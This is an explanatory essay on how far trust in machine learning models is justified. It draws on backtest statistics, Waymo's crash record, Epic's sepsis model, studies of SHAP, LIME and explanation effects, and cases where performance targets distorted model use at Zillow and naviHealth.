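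SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. For 1,000 strategies and a σ of 0.32, SR₀ is about 1.03. The deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ((SR − SR₀)/*s*), where SR is the chosen strategy's ratio and *s* is its standard error. The correction makes *s* larger for strategies prone to occasional heavy losses.

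If the best of 1,000 strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, the confidence that it reflects more than luck is only 71% after correcting for the number of strategies tried. The strategy would need a ratio of about 1.55 to reach 95%. Without the correction, a ratio of 1.2 looks overwhelming, since a single strategy would reach it by luck about once in 13,500 tries.

Using the correction requires knowing how many strategies the firm tried. An investor who sees only the winning backtest does not know this, and the firm's own managers may not either if developers discarded their failures without recording them. The count is also hard to define, because 1,000 variations on one idea amount to fewer than 1,000 independent strategies, while a training program may search far more than 1,000 formulas to produce one model. Held-out data do not solve the problem if developers compare all 1,000 models on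 them and keep the winner. The ten years of good backtests at the British hedge fund that rejected its best model were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

Opacity also makes chance patterns harder to remove. Cohen and colleagues note that unreasonable relationships are often hard to spot in an opaque model, which also has many more possible relationships to select from.

Trading with real money after choosing the strategy is a fair but slow test. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 needs about 2.7 years before its typical result would be statistically significant at the 95% level. With a ratio of 0.5, it needs nearly 11 years, and the market may have changed by then.

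### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has one of the strongest public track records of any system that relies on machine learning. Waymo says its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It takes its own crashes from federally required reports and the human ones from police records, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars. Human drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to compensate. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the company's injury crash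 rate is still about 74% lower than the human rate.

An outside study reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read several companies' descriptions of 977 incidents involving their driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. They excluded incidents they judged too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver.

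| Comparison | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: an airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

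These differences are too large for chance to explain. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in so small a count, the true reduction is probably at least 85%. Kalra and Paddock calculated such long distances partly because they considered deaths and small improvements. Detecting a large improvement in something as common as injury crashes takes much less driving.

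The outside study's results varied more by city. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries but cannot explain the lower overall crash rate. The study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, since no national rule requires companies to report mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

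Waymo has now driven close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but it does not pass, because those miles have not been free of deaths. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo. More careful driving could hardly have kept the Waymo out of the crash, but a count that ignores fault includes it. At the 2013 national rate, crashes would kill about three people over the distance Waymo has driven, so one or two deaths either way would greatly change the comparison. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

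A dispute in New York showed how fragile conclusions from such small counts are. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, which Open Plans produced with researchers at Hunter College, compared Waymo's cars with the city's taxis and ride-hailing cars instead of with ordinary drivers. Newspapers reported its finding that Waymo had the higher rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. Miller replied that the San Francisco crash made up a third of the statistical case. Gothamist's article on the report now carries a note in which the researchers cite "data discrepancies" in the city's figures, so the comparison is not safe to rely on. Open Plans calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but too short for definite conclusions.

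The suggestion to compare robotaxis with professional drivers is reasonable, however. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating that average shows that replacing ordinary drivers would improve safety, but a city considering robotaxis in place of taxis needs to know how they compare with taxi drivers. Waymo says there are no public data for that comparison across a wide range of crashes.

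The record also covers only certain driving conditions and combines many versions of the software. Waymo's cities have little snow, and its crash comparison excludes freeways. Most of its analysis pools all the miles since the service began, because each software release has too few miles to analyse alone. An update could therefore make the cars less safe without visibly changing the pooled results for some time. Waymo says it tests every new release separately before using it, and does not treat the crash record as proof that a release is safe enough.

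Crash rates can hide dangerous behaviour that has not yet led to a crash. In Austin, the school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses, including one that stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated the software on all affected cars by mid-November 2025. A year later, the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported three weeks after that that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

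This is consistent with the low crash rate, because a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be worse at a rare task. But a city official deciding whether to let the cars operate near schools needs results from encounters with school buses, and the 271 million miles behind the average include few of those.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals adopted one model on much less evidence. The patient-record software sold by Epic Systems, an American company, included a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model regularly recalculated a risk score for each patient, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by 2021. It was a form of logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of model, and was opaque to hospitals mainly because Epic kept the details confidential.

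*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but the study measured 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, but staff would have had to deal with nearly 7,000 alerts to find them.

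Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the threshold can trade missed cases against false alarms, but it cannot raise the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The study came from a single hospital, and the model may have done better elsewhere, which is a reason for each hospital to run its own test.

Such a test would have been far easier than proving that a car rarely kills anyone, because the model's failures were common. A hospital that looked back at 50 patients with sepsis would have found, at Michigan's rate, that the model had missed about 33 of them. Hospitals could easily overlook these misses in daily use, since doctors often recognised and treated the sepsis themselves and had no reason to record that the model had not alerted them. Many hospitals had bought Epic's software and used the model, but this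 was not evidence that its predictions were accurate.

In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic changed its definition of when sepsis begins to a more widely accepted one and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that uses those orders can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects an infection, by which point a warning is little help. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. This should make the predictions fit local patients better, but it also gives each hospital a slightly different model, so results from one hospital cannot establish the model's accuracy at another.

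## Do explanations make trust better founded?

Explanations often make people trust a model more, but they seldom make people better at noticing when it is wrong. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. That correlation would appear even if explanations raised trust in good and bad models alike. Trust is better founded only if people follow a model more often when it is right and overrule it more often when it is wrong.

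### How a Shapley explanation works

Researchers at AI laboratories study the calculations inside their models, but the explanation tools that most companies use only change a model's inputs and record how the output changes. SHAP, one of the most popular, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. In lending, the members are the facts about an applicant, and the winnings are the difference between the model's estimate for her and its estimate for a typical applicant.

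Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 5% chance of defaulting. It gives 25% to a woman who has large debts and started her job three months ago. The software has to divide the extra 20 points between the two facts. It starts with the typical applicant and swaps in the woman's facts one at a time. Swapping in her debts leaves the estimate at 5%, and then swapping in her time in the job raises it to 25%, so the job gets all 20 points. In the opposite order, the debts get all 20. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so each fact gets 10 points.

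For *n* facts, the Shapley value of fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of facts that leaves out *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of facts in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's estimate when the software swaps in only those facts. Thirty facts form over a billion sets, so the software usually takes a sample or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model. It also normally averages over many real applicants instead of starting from a single typical one.

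The result can be plausible but unfaithful to how the model works. The table compares the model above (A) with one that simply adds 10 points for each problem (B).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with neither problem | 5% | 5% |
| Estimate with large debts only | 5% | 15% |
| Estimate with a new job only | 5% | 15% |
| Estimate with both problems | 25% | 25% |
| Shapley value of the debts | 10 points | 10 points |
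| Shapley value of the new job | 10 points | 10 points |

The two models have identical explanations, but if the woman paid off her debts, her risk would fall to 5% under model A and only to 15% under model B. If the bank refuses anyone above 10%, she would then get the loan only under model A. A loan officer who saw "debts: 10, job: 10" would probably assume the bank was using model B.

Swapping facts also creates people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The model has learned nothing about such people, so its estimates for them are more or less arbitrary, but those estimates still affect the average.

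LIME, another widely used method, creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant and collects the model's estimate for each. It then fits a simple formula, with one weight per fact, that roughly matches those estimates. Because the copies are random, the weights can change from one run to the next. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), a data scientist in finance described LIME as "highly volatile". SHAP gave consistent results, but the data scientist added, "I'm not saying that's good enough." Consistency is not enough, since the software would give 10 and 10 for model A every time.

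### Data scientists who misread the tools

Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who accept it too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Five of the data scientists used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each fact its own curve and adds up the results, so people can read the model directly.

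Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump at age 38. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were testing for, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed that the model favoured 38-year-olds, but the jump came from a fault in the data, which the participant took for a real pattern.

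Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They gave about half of them, chosen at random, charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared the most important. These people had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the other participants did. Roughly two-thirds of all participants rated it highly for readiness, which was understandable because the models were right about 90% of the time on test data and the answers had no real consequences.

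Explanations may also make no difference to trust. *Users' trust in black-box machine learning algorithms* reports a study in which a small group of financial data analysts saw a neural network's predictions along with LIME explanations. The analysts already trusted the model, and the explanations did not change this. In interviews, they cared more about the quality of the data, the type of problem and the practical consequences. A small study can easily miss a modest effect, and trust that starts high has little room to rise. But the analysts were right to care about data quality, because the weights in a LIME explanation cannot show whether the underlying data are sound.

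### When people can see the whole model

If explanations of complex models are unreliable, a company could choose a model simple enough to show in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing the whole model helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

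In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw no formula and were told the model used eight facts, although following them more closely would have made them more accurate.

The researchers designed the last apartment so that the model would overprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000, corrected the prediction less than people who could not. Because the apartment was invented, there was no true price to compare their estimates with, but people shown the formula also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.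 A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, had much the same results.

The researchers suspected that the formula was drawing participants' attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those shown a formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. Still, the experiments suggest that a bank could take the simple precaution of having loan officers record their own opinion before they see the model's score.

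### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments measure separately how often people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants received written explanations, and some also saw the separate verdicts the AI had reached from the car's photographs and from its specifications.

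| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

People made about three more correct decisions in every 100 when they were given explanations, because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. They did not get better at spotting its errors. They rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

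Separate verdicts also raised accuracy by about two points, but people rejected significantly less of the wrong advice. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right in fewer than about 55% of cases, separate verdicts would lower their accuracy. An organisation might not notice that its model had got that much worse, particularly if its staff had become less likely to question it.

People were most influenced when the two verdicts agreed. They rejected only 25% of the wrong advice in those cases, compared with 37.5% when they could not see that the verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate a correct answer. Both verdicts also came from the same AI, so they were not independent, like the decisions of investors who copy one another.

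Explanations in fluent prose have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. A language model supplied predictions and, for most participants, a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but no style improved their accuracy. Further analysis suggested that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people noticed the attempt to persuade them.

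Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose. The experiment had only about 27 participants, a number inferred from its test statistics.

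Mishra and colleagues think explanations disappoint because they describe how the system reached its answer and add no evidence about the case itself. A loan officer who reads that low income raised the applicant's score still does not know whether the applicant will repay. Explanations are more useful when they include details people can check. If the explanation gives the income figure the model used, £1,800 a month, the officer can compare it with the applicant's payslip and may find a typing error.

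In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations tended to rely on it more, and those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on it less. These are only correlations, and people may check the evidence because they already distrust the system. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

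Research in medicine is more encouraging. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though not always. Yet clinicians often could not tell a system's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. Both findings can be true because a doctor who reads 50 explanations may notice that many are nonsense and conclude that the system is poor, but still not know which of the sensible-looking ones are wrong. Explanations may therefore help a hospital choose a system more than they help its doctors treat a patient.

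Reviews that count only what people say can overstate how much explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covered 57 studies of clinicians working with AI. In 28 of them, clinicians reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, but only 11 found a positive change in their observed behaviour. Some of those 11 counted fewer overrides or fewer second opinions as positive, which is an improvement only if the AI was right.

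### Explanations made to persuade colleagues

Inside companies, the people who produce explanations often want to win approval for a model. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, mostly data scientists, and many said that when they produced explanations, persuading others to trust the model often took priority. The list of factors described earlier, which persuaded the analysts to trust the churn model, served the same purpose.

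One interviewee, who had spent nearly a decade building customer models at large companies, described giving plots and other material to the internal audit, compliance and fair lending teams. As those teams became more comfortable, they let the data scientists use more types of model and required less monitoring. This is reasonable if the teams had examined several models and found them sound, but worrying if they relaxed because of the plots themselves, since a persuasive chart is no reason to monitor a model less. A few interviewees implied that merely including an explanation reassured people, as a sign of "due diligence".

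The same conversations could improve a model. An interviewee in healthcare said discussions with colleagues in other roles sometimes revealed that a fact was wrongly coded or was biasing the results. Another team built its model to guarantee that higher grades or test scores could never count against an applicant, and users could rely on this without following the rest of the calculation. Such a guarantee is a property of the model, whereas a chart of important factors is a summary that may leave out what matters. Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, so these accounts show what happens in some companies, not how common it is.

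Explanations that win people's trust can also end the questioning that makes explanations useful. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that a decision-maker can learn from an explanation only by questioning it, while trusting a system means setting such questions aside. The paper suggests assigning the trusting and the questioning to different people. But one person can trust a model on routine cases and question it on unusual ones. The conflict is greatest for an operator who must approve hundreds of similar cases a day.

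### A trading firm and its neural network

A firm that trades with its own model has less reason to settle for a reassuring explanation, since a mistaken one can lose it money. At the trading firm that Borch and Min studied, people explained the neural network's predictions partly in human terms (anthropomorphically) and partly in machine terms (technomorphically). This mixture led to the comparison with companionship between species.

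A shepherd can learn what a dog will do in a familiar field without knowing what the dog smells. Similarly, a trader who works with the network may learn which market conditions usually lead it to buy, and notice when it behaves oddly. This knowledge is useful, but it comes from watching the system perform, so it is least reliable in a market that neither the trader nor the network has seen before.

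Even after all this work, people may be unable to explain how the network arrives at its predictions. Hansen and Borch call this "critical model uncertainty". In their account, financial firms use machine learning to reduce their uncertainty about markets, but become uncertain about why the model predicts what it does. The firms may still profit from using it.

### Is reliability enough?

Some philosophers argue that people can justifiably trust a system without an explanation if it has proved reliable. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointed out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain how lithium steadies mood. Medical theories have often been convincing but wrong, so London preferred careful tests of results.

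Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that people can justifiably believe an opaque algorithm's results if the process behind them is reliable. Evidence of reliability can include the algorithm's track record, tests of the software, checks on how it responds to altered conditions, and the expert knowledge that went into it. They add that a justified belief in the result is not enough to justify a doctor in acting on it, because ethical questions remain.

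Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, drew the opposite conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). As Kaur and colleagues summarise her objection, explanations added afterwards may not faithfully represent what the model does. Rudin argued that if an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also disputed that simpler models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful categories, such as loan records. Kaur and colleagues' experiment supports her on this point. Their readable GAM had a test accuracy of 0.907, compared with 0.904 for the more complex model. People also answered more questions correctly about the GAM's charts than about SHAP's. Her position is harder to defend for images and sound, because a single pixel means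 nothing to a reader.

A change in interest rates is a problem for both sides. If rates rise from 2% to 6%, a borrower with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage pays £12,000 a year in interest instead of £4,000. The lending model described earlier learned from ten years of low rates, so its record is little evidence of how it would perform on such borrowers. London's comparison with aspirin is weak here, because human bodies change much less from one decade to the next than household finances do. Durán and Jongsma have a better answer, since their evidence includes tests under altered conditions. The bank could test the model on loans from an earlier period of high rates, if it still has the records.

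A credit officer with a readable model could see that the formula ignores mortgage payments and expect it to become less accurate as soon as rates rise. The officer still could not tell from the formula how many borrowers will default, and the predictions would get worse just as an opaque model's would. The officer would also have to look at the right part of the formula. People in the apartment experiments often failed to do this, even though the bathroom figure was in front of them.

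Explanations of opaque models are less helpful when conditions change. In *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021) draw on their experience of machine learning projects at the European Central Bank. They warn that retraining a model on new data can change the explanation for a case even if the case has not changed. Staff then have to work out whether the new explanation reflects a change in the economy or only in the model.

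Rudin's position is strongest when using a model would change the conditions that produced its data. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The project trained a neural network and a less accurate but readable set of rules on the same records. One of the rules was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often in the records because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A model that used this pattern could have scored highly on past data and still led hospitals to send patients with asthma home.

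The team decided the neural network was too risky to use because it might have learned the same pattern, and others nobody had spotted. Doctors could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma. Someone without that knowledge might have accepted it, as the data scientist accepted the jump in earnings at age 38. A trial in real hospitals could also have revealed the problem, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without the care that was keeping them alive.

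## What do performance targets and usage targets do to trust?

Targets can make a model look more trusted, or more trustworthy, than it is. When people's pay or standing depends on a number, they find ways to reach it, and some of those ways distort the records others use to judge the model. But targets can also improve decisions, because people who are free to overrule a model often use that freedom badly.

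Organisations set three main kinds of target around a model. A score target is the accuracy, or similar measure, that the model must reach in tests. A result target is something the business must achieve with the model's help. A usage target is how much managers require staff to use the model.

| Target | Example at a bank | What the bank wants | How people can reach the number without it |
|---|---|---|---|
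| Score | The lending model gets 85% of test cases right | Good decisions about new applicants | Leave hard cases out of the test; keep trying versions until one passes |
| Result | 5,000 new loans a month | Profitable lending | Approve riskier applicants |
| Usage | 80% of loan officers use the model each week | Better or quicker decisions | Open the score and ignore it |

### How a number replaces the thing it measures

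In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A score target can fail in this way without anyone cheating, because the version that passes may just be lucky, like the best of many backtests. Suppose a bank will use a lending model only if it gets at least 85% of 500 test cases right, and the developers can only build models that are right 83% of the time. Each version has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If the developers test ten versions whose mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 75% chance that at least one will pass.

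Targets for business results make those results a worse measure of the model's quality. While loan officers lend only to people the model rates as safe, a rise in the number of good loans is some evidence that the model works well. If the bank then demands 5,000 loans a month, officers may accept applicants with worse scores. The number of loans will rise, but it will no longer reflect how well the model finds good borrowers.

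Usage targets remove a warning that managers would otherwise get when operators stop using a model. Suppose 60 of a bank's 100 loan officers consult a model by choice, and only 30 still do after an update makes it worse. Managers can see from the drop that something has gone wrong. If a usage target keeps the figure at 80 before and after the update, managers will have to find out about the problem some other way.

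People who chase a number may forget that it isn't the real goal. Accounting researchers call this "surrogation". For example, a manager who set out to please customers may start to treat the satisfaction score as if it were satisfaction. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) describes an experiment in which participants acted as managers carrying out a company's strategy. Those paid according to a single measure of the strategy were more inclined to treat the measure as the strategy itself than those paid according to several. A short experiment cannot show how long such confusion would last in a real job.

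Gaming and surrogation damage trust differently. A loan officer who opens the model's score only to meet a usage target still knows what she thinks of the model, although the usage log will mislead her manager. A manager who has come to see high usage as success may stop asking whether the model is any good.

### Zillow's home-buying target

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. Shareholders later sued, alleging that the company had misled them about this business. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises their complaint. The judge had to accept the allegations as true when deciding whether the case could go ahead, so they are not findings of fact.

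In February 2019 Zillow's chief executive, Richard Barton, announced a goal of $20 billion in revenue over five years and a target of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. To price each home, Zillow used a model called the Zestimate to estimate its current value, and a pricing expert adjusted the estimate. Other models then forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert, which it said demonstrated "the confidence we have in the Zestimate".

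The complaint alleges that Zillow was nevertheless missing its buying targets and had concluded that its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. It started Project Ketchup to catch up. Between about June and August 2021, managers added increases, called "overlays", to the prices the algorithm and the analysts had produced. According to the 2022 order, the average increase was 4% to 8%. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington describes increases of up to 7%, after which purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

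Zillow had some reason to raise its offers. It aimed to make or lose no more than 2% on each home, and in the second quarter of 2021 it had made nearly 6%, which suggested that it could afford to pay more. Paying 4% more for each home would have cut the profit to roughly 2%, and paying 7% more would have produced a loss of about 1%, both within Zillow's target range. But its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told an investment conference that "a good chunk" of the profit had come from rising house prices. The higher offers therefore made sense only if prices kept rising at a similar pace.

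According to the complaint, Zillow told investors that it was buying more homes because it had improved its pricing models and demand was strong. It did not mention the overlays. An investor could easily have taken the extra purchases as evidence that the models were working well, when managers had raised the models' prices by hand.

In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and lay off a quarter of its workforce. It had overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and expected to write down their value by as much as $569 million, or about $32,000 per home. The day before, Bloomberg had reported that Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. If the 18,000 homes had cost about that much each, the write-down was around 8% of the purchase price, close to the size of the overlays.

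This fits the shareholders' account but doesn't prove it, because a slowing market could have caused an equally large loss. Zillow had also cut what it paid contractors, who then turned down work, so unsold homes piled up and cost money to hold. The company said it had been unable to predict house prices accurately enough to make this "a safe business to be in", and also blamed problems with planning and capacity.

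If the complaint is right, Zillow's managers distrusted its algorithm's prices, partly because those prices were not winning enough homes, although many people remember the company as having trusted the algorithm too much. Once the managers had changed the prices, nobody could tell from Zillow's profits and losses how good the original ones had been. Zillow could still have tested the algorithm by recording its original price for each home and comparing it with the eventual sale price. A stronger test would have been to leave the managers' changes off a random sample of offers.

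A federal appeals court upheld the decision to let shareholders sue Zillow as a group, in a ruling reproduced by Zillow Group (2026) in its petition to the Supreme Court. Zillow had argued that it did not reveal the overlays until later in November 2021, after the period the lawsuit covers. In making this argument, Zillow did not deny using the overlays. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal on 5 October (*Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). A judge has scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

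### naviHealth and the predicted length of stay

At naviHealth, a staff target allegedly held people to a model, unlike the business target that allegedly led Zillow's managers to depart from one. naviHealth, part of the large American health insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages care after hospital for patients in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover, mainly to older people. Its software, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate, among other things, how long someone will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility.

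In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and had later narrowed the target to 1%. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours.

Staff would be unlikely to meet such a target by chance, even if it applied only to their average. Suppose a care coordinator handles 100 patients whose predicted stays average 16.6 days. The predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. The coordinator's average will then miss the 1% band about five times out of six. To meet the target regularly, the coordinator would have to let the predictions influence when patients leave.

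The predictions would then partly cause the outcomes they forecast. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 because the software predicted 16.6 days, many patients will leave at about that time, and the forecast will look accurate in the records even if they needed another week. Anyone checking the software would have to look at what happened afterwards, such as falls at home or returns to hospital.

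*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom the software appears to have predicted a stay of 16.6 days in 2019, before UnitedHealth acquired naviHealth. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth denied further cover on the 17th day. A single case could be a coincidence, or the patient could have been ready to leave. The report relies on press coverage for the alleged employee goals, although the subcommittee's staff had reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers.

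UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict as a planning tool in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says the predictions help care coordinators arrange things such as home care and safety equipment before a patient leaves. Coordinators can approve care but cannot deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to medical directors. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the software.

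nH Predict's predictions could affect who is denied care even if doctors made every denial. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, so the coordinators' referrals largely determine which cases the doctors see. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care. A patient reviewed on day 17 could lose cover a week earlier than one reviewed on day 24. The company adds that coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgement, and that regular reviews are consistent with federal rules.

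#### What the denial rates can show

According to the Senate report, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed the requests. But decisions about admission are separate from decisions about how long a patient stays. A company presentation from January 2022 described coordinators using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the presentation was wrong if it meant that the software decided admissions. The company later stated in a court filing that coordinators have not used the software for any part of admission reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it in some way before then.

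The denials continued after that date. In a letter to the company, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cite government figures showing that UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. A general effort to save money would explain these figures at least as well as excessive trust in the software.

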